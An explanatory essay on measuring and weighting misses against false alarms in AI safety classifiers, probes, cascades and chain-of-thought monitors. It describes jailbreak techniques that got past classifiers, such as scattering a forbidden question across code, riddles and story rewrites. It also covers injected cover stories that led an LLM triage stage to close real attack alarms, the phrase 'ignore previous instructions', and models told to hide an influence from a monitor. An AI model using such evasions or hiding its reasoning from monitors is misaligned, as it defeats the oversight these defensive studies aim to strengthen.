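Operators rarely publish how much weight they give each type of error, but Google DeepMind has done so. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model answering the request, so it takes very little compute to run. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google deployed with Gemini.

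They trained the probes with ordinary log loss, which treats both errors alike, and brought in costs afterwards. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points, then chose the threshold and the best of the 100 by a weighted average of error rates. The weights were:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for misses
- 2 for false alarms on difficult harmless requests, such as a question about how a past break-in worked.

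These weights count the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because they apply to rates, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss depends on the prevalence of attacks. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms (99,999 divided by 10). At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it counts as much as only about 100. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by the rarity of attacks but give no prevalence, so the figure of 10,000 depends on an assumed one.

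The low weight on difficult harmless requests may also reflect their rarity. If ordinary requests are 25 times as common, then with weights of 50 for ordinary requests and 2 for difficult ones, every false alarm counts equally. If difficult requests are rarer than that, a false alarm on one of them counts more than a false alarm on an ordinary request.

The weights cover nine test sets in three groups. The published totals match a calculation that averages the error rates within each group and then applies the weights, so each of the five attack sets has a weight of 1 and each of the two sets of ordinary traffic has a weight of 25. However, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using only short ordinary requests and short attacks, so the weight of 2, long conversations and jailbreaks had no effect on it.

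An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues raised it because the miss rates were extremely high. The table compares the two weightings for the probe design they selected, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to do the same job:

| Test set | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
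| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Difficult harmless requests | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Difficult harmless conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| *Misses* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long texts | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
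| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

On a million short requests with ten attacks among them, weighting misses more heavily would catch about 0.8 more attacks and add about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 6,000 per extra attack caught. The trade is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, as the final weights imply at this prevalence, but not if it is only as bad as 2,000, as the earlier weights imply.

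The threshold was set using plain, short attacks, and the probe misses 8.6% of those. It misses 42.5% of requests rewritten as stories, and an attacker can use a language model to do the rewriting. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

The same project also used an objective that resembles the minimax game. Kramár and colleagues searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They scored each design by the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false alarms for ordinary traffic and 4 on misses. If these were the only two errors and a single threshold controlled both, the best score would occur where the miss rate was 50 times the false-alarm rate. Because of these weights, the worst-case objective still favored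 few false alarms over few misses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set explicit limits on false alarms instead of weighting errors. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check a model's answers as the model writes them. For training data, they wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate examples from it.

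Sharma and colleagues set a first version of their system to limit only misses, making it as hard to fool as possible. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

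For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. Under one limit, a Neyman–Pearson constraint, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on a collection of real multi-turn conversations.

With classifiers, the model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Some of these attempts used methods that were not in the classifiers' training data. On 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

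The false-alarm rate was much higher for people who ask about chemistry:

| Harmless items | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Real traffic | 0.38% more than before |
| Real users' questions about chemistry | 3.4% more than before |
| MMLU chemistry questions (school and college level) | 1.5% |
| GPQA chemistry questions (expert level) | 26.05% |

A chemist with expert questions could therefore encounter about 70 times as many false alarms as the average user. For this group, c_F may also be higher, since specialists have fewer other places to get an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had lower false-alarm rates on these questions at the same level of protection. So some false alarms occur because the classifier is not good enough at chemistry, and a better classifier can remove them without missing more attacks.

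Including generated examples of permitted content in the training data improved detection by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers could then separate attacks from the harmless requests that set the thresholds. Some attacks came from automated red teaming, in which a language model searches for jailbreaks. Training on every apparently successful one made the classifiers refuse too much, since many no longer got an answer to the original harmful question. Sharma and colleagues kept only attacks whose answers overlapped with a real answer to that question. When they used these attacks, they could add almost as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

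With the improved method and the original list of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic, compared with 44% for the first version. Fewer of the old attacks also succeeded, so the improvement came from better classifiers and not just a higher threshold. But the attackers had written those attacks against the first version, and nobody had yet tried to find the new version's weak points.

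Later testers found weak points in classifiers of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. Other attacks have the model answer in riddles or replace chemical names with harmless words, which a classifier that sees only the answer can't interpret. Such disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

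Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation the system needed by having a smaller model check everything first.

### How a cascade divides the two errors

A cascade sends every item through a first stage that uses little compute and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the operator can lower its threshold. In one system, Cunningham and colleagues limited misses by setting the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They limited false alarms by setting the second threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of a collection of real conversations.

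The final system uses a probe as its first stage and a second classifier to check the exchanges the probe escalates. When the system ran alongside real traffic for a month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so the second stage released about 99% of what it received. The final score for an escalated exchange combines the two classifiers' scores with nearly equal weights. This works better than either score alone because the classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

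The probe's training also treats the two errors differently. The probe checks an answer continuously, so it has many chances to detect a harmful answer, but one brief false alarm stops a harmless answer entirely. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and weight each position in a training example in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is a constant. The positions with the highest averaged scores therefore dominate the loss, which heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless answer but barely penalizes a low score on the innocent opening of a harmful one.

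Four systems went through similar tests, in which testers tried to get them to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Refused in real traffic | Vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
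| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest gain is that the final system uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the change in design explains little of that drop. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also not evidence of a stronger system, because the exchange classifier's rate would produce 1.8 on average over that many attempts. The attack tests also used different questions, rewards and guarded models, which makes the comparison less certain.

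Kramár and colleagues use a cascade in which a probe passes requests that score below one threshold, blocks those that score above another, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone.

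If the second stage of a cascade can only release items that the first stage flagged, it can't recover an attack that the first stage missed, and it may release some that the first stage caught. For example, if the first stage detects 99% of attacks and the second detects 95% of those passed to it, the cascade catches about 94%, so adding the second stage raises the miss rate from 1% to about 6%.

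### When the second stage discards real attacks

Canale's simulation measures this loss. Over a day and a half, the first stages of one pipeline detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised 49 false alarms. A language model then read the evidence behind each alarm and closed those it judged harmless. The last column counts detected attacks that were left with no open alarm:

| Final stage | False alarms a day | Share of all attacks found | Detected attacks lost |
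|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 53% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 30% | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 37% | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with restrictions | 7.3 | 38% | 11 of 39 |

Each model removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31–44% of the detected attacks. Flash-lite removed 45 false alarms and dismissed 17 attacks, about 2.6 false alarms for each attack. By the cost formula, using it makes sense only if a missed attack is less than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which is implausible for a break-in.

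However, the simulated company of 200 people has about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and nothing else changed, flash-lite would remove about 2,600 false alarms for each attack it lost, and an overworked team might reasonably accept that. The share of attacks lost is therefore more likely to hold at a real company than the ratio of false alarms removed to attacks lost, though that share was also measured on invented attacks.

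An attacker can also write some of the text that the final stage reads. In another of Canale's tests, an attacking model put cover stories into fields that a real intruder would control, such as a note saying that the site's engineers had authorized a program for an urgent repair. Given eight tries, the attacking model got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed on its own. Direct orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked.

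The restrictions in the last row of the table let the model close an alarm only if it states at least 90% confidence and the earlier stages scored the risk below 0.9. They saved six of the 17 lost attacks but added about seven false alarms over the test. Canale's recommended pipeline goes further by sending high-risk alarms straight to analysts and giving the model better evidence about the rest. In three simulated periods it detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those depended on the model's judgment. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it lost four attacks in three new periods.

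Most of the attacks this pipeline missed never reached the model. The pipeline found 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had in mind when tuning its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other kinds.

Canale also trained a small model for the final stage by reinforcement learning, with rewards that turned out to favor closing alarms:

| | Close the alarm | Send it to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | −1 | +0.5 |
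| False alarm | +1 | 0 |

If an alarm is real with probability p, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it on, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. These rewards make a missed attack only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Before training with these rewards, the model wrongly closed 36% of alarms about kinds of attack it had not seen. In six training runs, that figure rose to between 43% and 86%.

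Making the penalty for closing a real attack five times as large gave mixed results, partly because of the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers close a real attack and four send it on. The adjusted values are −1 and +1 whether the original rewards are −1 and +0.5 or −5 and +0.5. The rescaling cancels the larger penalty, so a developer who reads only the reward table would overestimate how much training discourages misses.

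### A guardrail that adapts to its own errors

The Chinese security company Sangfor retrains its guard model whenever a new threat gets past it. Ming, Chen and colleagues report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that on an unfamiliar threat, the model usually errs mainly through misses or mainly through false alarms. It caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and flagged 17.8% of harmless requests about gambling. With attacks framed as role-play, it caught 97.4% but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. Always favoring fewer misses would have helped with the gambling requests but worsened the false alarms on role-play.

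To correct this, language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful. The deployed guard model then labels each one eight times. Ming and colleagues call an example hard if the model gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. They keep every hard example and some easy ones, with proportionally more from the class that the model already handles well. The choice of easy examples mattered:

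| Training examples kept | Gambling: misses | Gambling: false alarms | Role-play: misses | Role-play: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 57.4% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| All | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Hard only | 10.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Hard, plus selected easy | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Keeping only hard examples made both errors worse here than using all the examples did. Concentrating on the weaker class can correct a one-sided model, but the model also needs examples it already classifies correctly. DuoGuard's adversarial game similarly adds only misclassified rewrites to the training data, but it keeps the original data, which may provide those examples.

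If the retrained model falls slightly short, Sangfor adds a round of GRPO that penalizes misses more than false alarms. Whether the model is released then depends on its F1 score, which weights both errors equally. On a test set that is half harmful, a model can reach an F1 of 95, the score Sangfor requires on the new threat, by missing 9.5% of attacks and raising no false alarms, or by missing no attacks and flagging 10.5% of harmless items. In a million requests with 100 attacks, the first model would miss about 10 attacks, and the second would raise about 105,000 false alarms.

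From April to June 2026, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, taking 16 to 24 hours for each of the six that Ming and colleagues describe in detail. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good examples.

### Misses that nobody counts

An operator can estimate false alarms from real traffic. If a system refuses 0.05% of queries, its false alarms can't exceed 0.05% of queries. Real traffic gives no similar limit on misses. A monitor that correctly flags 60 attacks may have caught all 60 that occurred, or 60 out of 600, and its logs would look the same. Users may complain when their harmless questions go unanswered, but attackers won't complain when they get an answer, so an operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will tend to raise it.

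Companies look for misses in other ways. Sangfor hears about some from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests about gambling. It also searches for groups of conversations unlike anything in the guard model's training data, and people review a group once it contains at least 30 conversations. This can reveal a popular new attack, but a single careful attacker would never produce enough conversations to form a group that large.

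Most of the other evidence comes from paid attackers, and their results depend on who they are and how hard they try. No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

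## Measuring misses and weighing them against false alarms

Most misses in real traffic go unnoticed, so developers estimate the miss rate from test sets. They often combine it with the false-alarm rate into one score and choose the detector that scores highest. The score's formula sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, and this weighting can be far from the relative harm the two errors actually do.

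### How a symmetric score can choose the wrong detector

Suppose detector A catches 99% of harmful items and passes 80% of harmless ones, while detector B catches 90% of harmful items and passes 90% of harmless ones. The last row of the table assumes that 1% of items are harmful and that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 1% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
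| Balanced accuracy | 0.895 | 0.90 |
| g-mean² (detection rate × pass rate) | 0.792 | 0.81 |
| F1, half of items harmful | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| F1, 1% of items harmful | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| Cost per item, in false alarms | 0.298 | 1.099 |

B has higher balanced accuracy and g-mean² than A, but its cost is nearly four times as high and even exceeds the cost of flagging everything (0.99). Out of 10,000 items, A misses 1 harmful item and B misses 10, while A raises 990 more false alarms. A is therefore the better choice whenever a miss is worse than 110 false alarms. If a miss were only as bad as 50 false alarms, B would have the lower cost, and the symmetric scores would match the cost ranking only by chance.

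F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It equals 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses. F1 leaves out the harmless items that the detector correctly passes, so it changes with the mix of items in the test. In this example, A has a slightly higher F1 than B when half the items are harmful, but B's is much higher when only 1% are.

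F1 also weighs misses against false alarms, at a ratio set by the score itself rather than chosen by an operator. At a score of F, one more miss lowers F1 about as much as 2/F − 1 more false alarms, which is 1.2 false alarms at a score of 0.9 and 12 at B's score of 0.153.

### g-mean² and monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehavior. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed g-mean² for such monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The simplest version of g-mean² is the product in the table above, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses as its main score.

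The product sensibly gives a score of zero to a monitor that flags everything, since it passes no harmless items, and to one that flags nothing, since it catches no harmful ones. Balanced accuracy gives both monitors 50%. When half the items are harmful, F1 gives 67% to the monitor that flags everything.

A blog post, *CoT monitorability* (2026), adds that F1 depends on prevalence, meaning how often the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves less often, its monitor's F1 falls even if the monitor works as well as before. *CoT monitorability* separates the question of whether to trust a model from whether anyone can check that trust, and g-mean² addresses only the second. That is a good reason to leave prevalence out when comparing models' transparency, but someone choosing a monitor to deploy still needs it, because it determines how many false alarms come with each attack caught.

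g-mean² also rewards balance. At A's error rates, one more percentage point of misses lowers it by 0.008, and one more point of false alarms lowers it by 0.0099. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore let A miss more. A single value also fits very different monitors. In the work of Xiong and colleagues, the best average for one model, Qwen3-4B, was 0.639. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 80% would score about that, as would one that catches 99% and passes 64.5%, or the reverse.

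Tests of these monitors often add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint led to the model's answer. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, give the full formula for such tests, which in simpler symbols is

g-mean² = min(1, d/R) · √(P₁·P₀), with R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

Here d is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. P₁ is its pass rate when the hint was present but the model didn't give the hinted answer, and P₀ is its pass rate when there was no hint. The model gives the hinted answer in a share p₁ of runs with the hint and p₀ of runs without it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form to test whether training models to reason briefly makes them harder to monitor.

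Dividing by R corrects for hinted answers that the model would have given anyway. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 50% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it. At least 60% of the hinted answers in runs with the hint are due to the hint, so R is 0.6. If the monitor flags 48% of those hinted answers, the formula gives a detection rate of 0.48/0.6, or 80%.

Fu and colleagues prove that this is only an upper limit. The 80% assumes that every flag fell on an answer the hint caused. If as many flags as possible fell on the other answers, the monitor detected only (0.48 + 0.6 − 1)/0.6, or 13%, of the answers the hint caused. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 87%, and more runs would not narrow that range. For one model that Fu and colleagues trained to explain itself better, the usual score rose by 12.45 points on one task, but the score computed with the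 lower limit fell by 6.22. They note that OpenAI's researchers published equivalent limits in October 2026.

Reporting the parts of g-mean² separately can reveal differences that the product hides. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added irrelevant details to prompts, such as the fact that a poem's author is vegan. Some prompts mentioned the detail in passing, and others told the model to act on it and hide having done so. When the model's task was to rate something, the results were:

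| | Mentioned in passing | Told to use and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced ratings detected | 57.4% | 68.5% |
| Uninfluenced ratings passed, detail present | 71.9% | 52.6% |
| Ratings passed, no detail present | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| g-mean² | 0.486 | 0.496 |

The monitor's detection rate was 11 percentage points higher in one condition than in the other, but g-mean² hardly changed because false alarms rose too. The extra false alarms all came from prompts with an irrelevant detail. In traffic where such prompts are very rare, the overall false-alarm rate would be close to 0.2% in both conditions, but g-mean² weights the two pass rates equally.

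In a coding test with explicit instructions, the model followed them so often that only 15 uninfluenced cases remained. The monitor flagged all 15, which would make g-mean² zero. Duzan and Cooper Stickland report no score for that test because this result is also consistent with the monitor passing as many as 20.4% of uninfluenced cases.

### Scores for a whole ROC curve

Other metrics measure a detector's performance across thresholds. The table gives four of them for the two models with crossing ROC curves from the discussion of unequal costs. The wide model is the running example, where harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(3,1). The narrow model's harmful scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

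| Score | Question it answers | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | How high are the two error rates where they are equal? | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Area under the ROC curve | How often does a random harmful item outscore a random harmless one? | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | How much harm can we catch with a fixed number of reviewers? | 75% | 26% |
| False-alarm rate at 0.1% misses | How many false alarms would a strict limit on misses cause? | 54% | 32% |

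The narrow model is worse on the first three scores and much better on the last. An operator who must keep misses to 0.1% should use it, but would choose the wrong model by comparing areas. The area averages over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, including many that the operator would never accept. The equal error rate describes a single threshold, which is the right one only if the two error rates should be weighted equally there.

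The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is a useful measure for a company with a fixed review team, and most operators of deployed safeguards report something like it. But the detection rate at 1% false alarms does not help someone who could tolerate 30%.

### Cost curves

A cost curve shows which detector is cheapest over a whole range of costs and prevalences. The horizontal axis is

x = π·c_M / (π·c_M + (1−π)·c_F)

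The horizontal axis, x, is the share of the cost that would come from misses if the detector got every item wrong. The vertical axis is the expected cost as a fraction of that worst case, which equals x·FNR + (1−x)·FPR. Each detector at a fixed threshold is therefore a straight line from its false-alarm rate (FPR) on the left to its miss rate (FNR) on the right.

Detector B is a flat line at 0.10. Detector A starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.01, crossing B at x = 0.53. Never flagging and flagging everything are the two diagonals. Translating x back into cost ratios gives the cheapest option for each range:

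| Cheapest option | Cost ratio, 1% harmful | Cost ratio, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | below 11 | below 1,111 |
| Detector B | 11 to 110 | 1,111 to 11,110 |
| Detector A | 110 to 7,920 | 11,110 to about 800,000 |
| Flag everything | above 7,920 | above about 800,000 |

An operator rarely knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but may be able to give a range. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss is between 300 and 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, A is the right choice across the whole range. If only 0.01% of items are harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad, neither detector is worth using. The operator would then need a detector with far fewer false alarms, or a way to make each false alarm less damaging.

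Wan and Han (2026), in *Strength Is Not Value*, follow a similar procedure for rules that find errors in databases. They report precision, the detection rate and the numbers of misses and false alarms before applying any costs. They introduce a cost ratio only when they have to pick a single rule, and then test whether their conclusions hold at other ratios. Their results also show that a convenient substitute score can mislead. One rule scored above 0.98 on a standard measure of how well the data obey it, yet it found less than 1% of the errors they had planted.

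### How many harmful items a test needs

All of these comparisons assume that the error rates are known, which is hardest for very low miss rates. If the true miss rate is α, a detector catches all of n independent harmful items with probability (1−α)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1−δ that the miss rate is at most α, a test with no misses must make that probability δ or less, which requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α)

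Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 1% requires 299 harmful test items if the detector misses none of them. The requirement rises to 2,995 items for a miss rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. For the 0.1% rate, it rises to about 4,700 items if the detector misses one and about 6,300 if it misses two.

Redwood's detector missed two of 2,447 injurious passages, a rate of 0.08%, but the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.26%. Small tests leave the miss rate much less certain. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds g-mean² for some of its tests if there are fewer than three positive cases. Three cases are enough to compute a score, but if a monitor catches all three, the same upper limit on its miss rate is still 63%.

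A good detector can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true miss rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% that the developer wants to show, it will still miss at least one of 2,995 items about a quarter of the time. Developers who want to be confident of passing therefore need more items than the minimum, and before they see the results they must decide how many misses to allow.

Finding enough harmful items is also hard. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, a random sample of real traffic would need about 30 million items to include 2,995 harmful ones, and someone would have to label them all. Developers write or generate attacks instead, which makes the sample larger but less like real attacks.

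Generated attacks are often not independent either. Suppose a test's 2,995 harmful prompts are all paraphrases of 50 requests, and the detector catches either every version of a request or none. The test then has an effective sample size of 50, so finding no misses shows only that the miss rate is below 5.8%.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The same reasoning can set a threshold that meets a Neyman–Pearson constraint on misses. The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which Tong, Feng and Li published in 2018, works with almost any detector that gives scores. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, describe the version that limits misses:

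1. Set aside n harmful items that the detector has not trained on.
2. Score them and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, so that the detector misses k−1 of the n items.
4. Choose the largest k for which the probability that the true miss rate exceeds α is at most δ.

For continuous scores, that probability is the chance of fewer than k misses among n items if each has a chance α of being missed:

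Σ from j = 0 to k−1 of C(n, j)·αʲ·(1−α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With k = 1 the sum is (1−α)ⁿ, so the smallest sample that can give a guarantee is again the one in the sample-size rule.

The guarantee requires a stricter threshold than a developer would need if the miss rate were known exactly. In the running example, a miss rate of exactly 1% means 25% false alarms. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the developer typically needs:

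| Harmful items set aside | Threshold | Typical miss rate | Typical false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | lowest score | 0.33% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5th lowest | 0.50% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 84th lowest | 0.84% | 27% |

Collecting more harmful items therefore reduces false alarms even with the same detector and limit. The algorithm does not limit the false-alarm rate. Gruffaz and colleagues note that this rate depends heavily on how well the scores separate the two classes.

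The items in the first step have to be new because selecting on the test data makes results look too good. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured this effect for software that looks for attacks in records of a computer's activity. When they used the last version of each model instead of the version that did best on the test data, the average score was between 0.16 and 0.33 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Guan and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using 60% of their runs to decide which test questions to keep and the other 40% to compute g-mean².

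### Miss rates too low to observe

The umbrella algorithm needs at least 299 harmful examples to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. Gruffaz and colleagues propose a method for cases where the desired miss rate is below one divided by the number of harmful examples. Their method puts the threshold beyond the most extreme harmful example, by a margin that depends on how the scores thin out near that extreme.

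For a score that is low for harmless items, the main version works as follows. Take roughly the √n lowest harmful scores and compute β, their average distance below the next score up. Then set the threshold below the lowest harmful score by

Δ = −β·ln(1−Q)

where Q is between 0 and 1. At Q = 0.95 the margin is about 3β. If the tail is exponential, so that each further step of β cuts the remaining share of items by the same factor, this margin multiplies the miss rate by 1−Q. With 400 harmful examples, the miss rate at the lowest score is around 1 in 400, and the margin lowers it to around 1 in 8,000. An assumption about the shape of the tail has replaced several thousand harmful examples that nobody collected.

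The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Gruffaz and colleagues assume that the distribution of the most extreme scores, suitably rescaled, quickly approaches one of a standard family. They exclude heavy tails, which could make the margin so large that the detector passes almost nothing. Some common distributions, such as the log-normal, approach the limit too slowly for the proof to apply. If the tail seems to end at a definite point, the method estimates that point and puts the threshold there instead.

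Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are hard and sometimes impossible to verify, and treat the theory mainly as motivation. The method is also sensitive to labeling mistakes, because one harmless item wrongly labeled harmful can become the most extreme example and shift the threshold for everything else.

They tested the method on data that included 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each test used a fifth of the data, with about 98 frauds. The last two columns give total costs in units of one false alarm, calculated from the average error counts:

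| Method | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments flagged | Cost if a miss = 1,000 | Cost if a miss = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value threshold | 0.2 | 91% | 52,000 | 56,000 |
| Umbrella algorithm | 0.7 | 79% | 45,000 | 59,000 |
| Logistic regression, misses weighted 1,000 | 7.9 | 4% | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Flagging everything | 0 | 100% | 57,000 | 57,000 |

The extreme-value threshold ranked first in the paper for this data set, but at a cost ratio of 1,000 its cost is five times that of logistic regression. At a ratio of 20,000, it costs about the same as flagging everything. On another data set, about corruption among public employees, the top-ranked version flagged 98% of the employees with no record of corruption.

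The ranking divides the number of harmless items passed by the number of misses, with misses counted as at least 0.1. Apart from that floor, the result is the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost above which flagging everything is cheaper than using the detector. This limit is useful, but it doesn't identify the cheapest detector at any lower ratio. The method may still be a good choice for someone who wants to clear a few payments with near certainty and check all the others.

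The real data also cannot confirm that the method meets its target miss rates. Each detector trained on about 394 frauds, so the target was well below 0.25%. Even catching all 492 frauds would have shown only that a detector's miss rate was below 0.61%. The better evidence comes from simulated data with exponential or nearly exponential tails, where Gruffaz and colleagues could calculate the true miss rate. With Q at 0.9 or higher, the method met its target of 0.03% for 500 harmful examples. But those simulations satisfy the assumption most in doubt for real data.

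### When the attacker or the traffic changes

Both methods assume that future harmful items come from the same distribution as the sample, so their results no longer apply once an adaptive attacker changes that distribution. In the running example with 1,000 harmful items, the threshold typically gives a miss rate of 0.5% and guarantees at most 1% with 95% confidence. If attackers then find a way to lower the scores of harmful items by 1, the miss rate rises to 5.8%, and if they lower them by 2, it rises to 28%.

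An extreme-value margin allows for some such changes, but attackers can exceed it because they search for the low-scoring attacks of which the developer had no examples. Recalibrating on the new attacks restores the guarantee for them, but it lapses again when the attackers respond to the new threshold.

A developer can instead test the detector against each attack method on a list and require it to pass every test. To show with 95% overall confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% for all of 20 methods, using a simple correction for multiple tests, the developer needs 5,989 harmful items per method with no misses, or about 120,000 in total. The guarantee then holds for whichever of the 20 methods an attacker uses, as long as the attacker uses it the way the testers did, but it doesn't cover methods that aren't on the list.

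The distribution can change without any attacker. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added instructions that a developer might use to keep a model focused, such as to treat non-engineering context as noise. In their coding test, this lowered the monitor's detection rate from 93% to 57%, even though nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A developer who had measured the miss rate only before adding the instructions would have thought it was 7% when it had risen to 43%.

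False-alarm thresholds can fail in the same way, and they can also fail because the sample used to set them was too small. Some of the systems that Moon and colleagues examined raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest score in a sample of N harmless items. If new harmless items resemble the sample, each has a 1 in N+1 chance of exceeding that maximum, so the false-alarm rate depends on how much data the developer collected. When Moon and colleagues set the threshold using smaller parts of one sample, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and test scores were unchanged.

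Even a sensible target for the false alarm rate is hard to hit precisely with a modest sample. Suppose a developer aims for 0.1% and picks a threshold that flags 10 of 10,000 harmless items. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%, or about 480 to 1,710 false alarms a day if the detector sees a million harmless items daily. New kinds of harmless activity can push the rate outside that range. In another of Moon and colleagues' examples, most false alarms came from network connections that had not appeared in training. An operator can at least notice these errors once the detector is in use and correct them.

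### What a report should include

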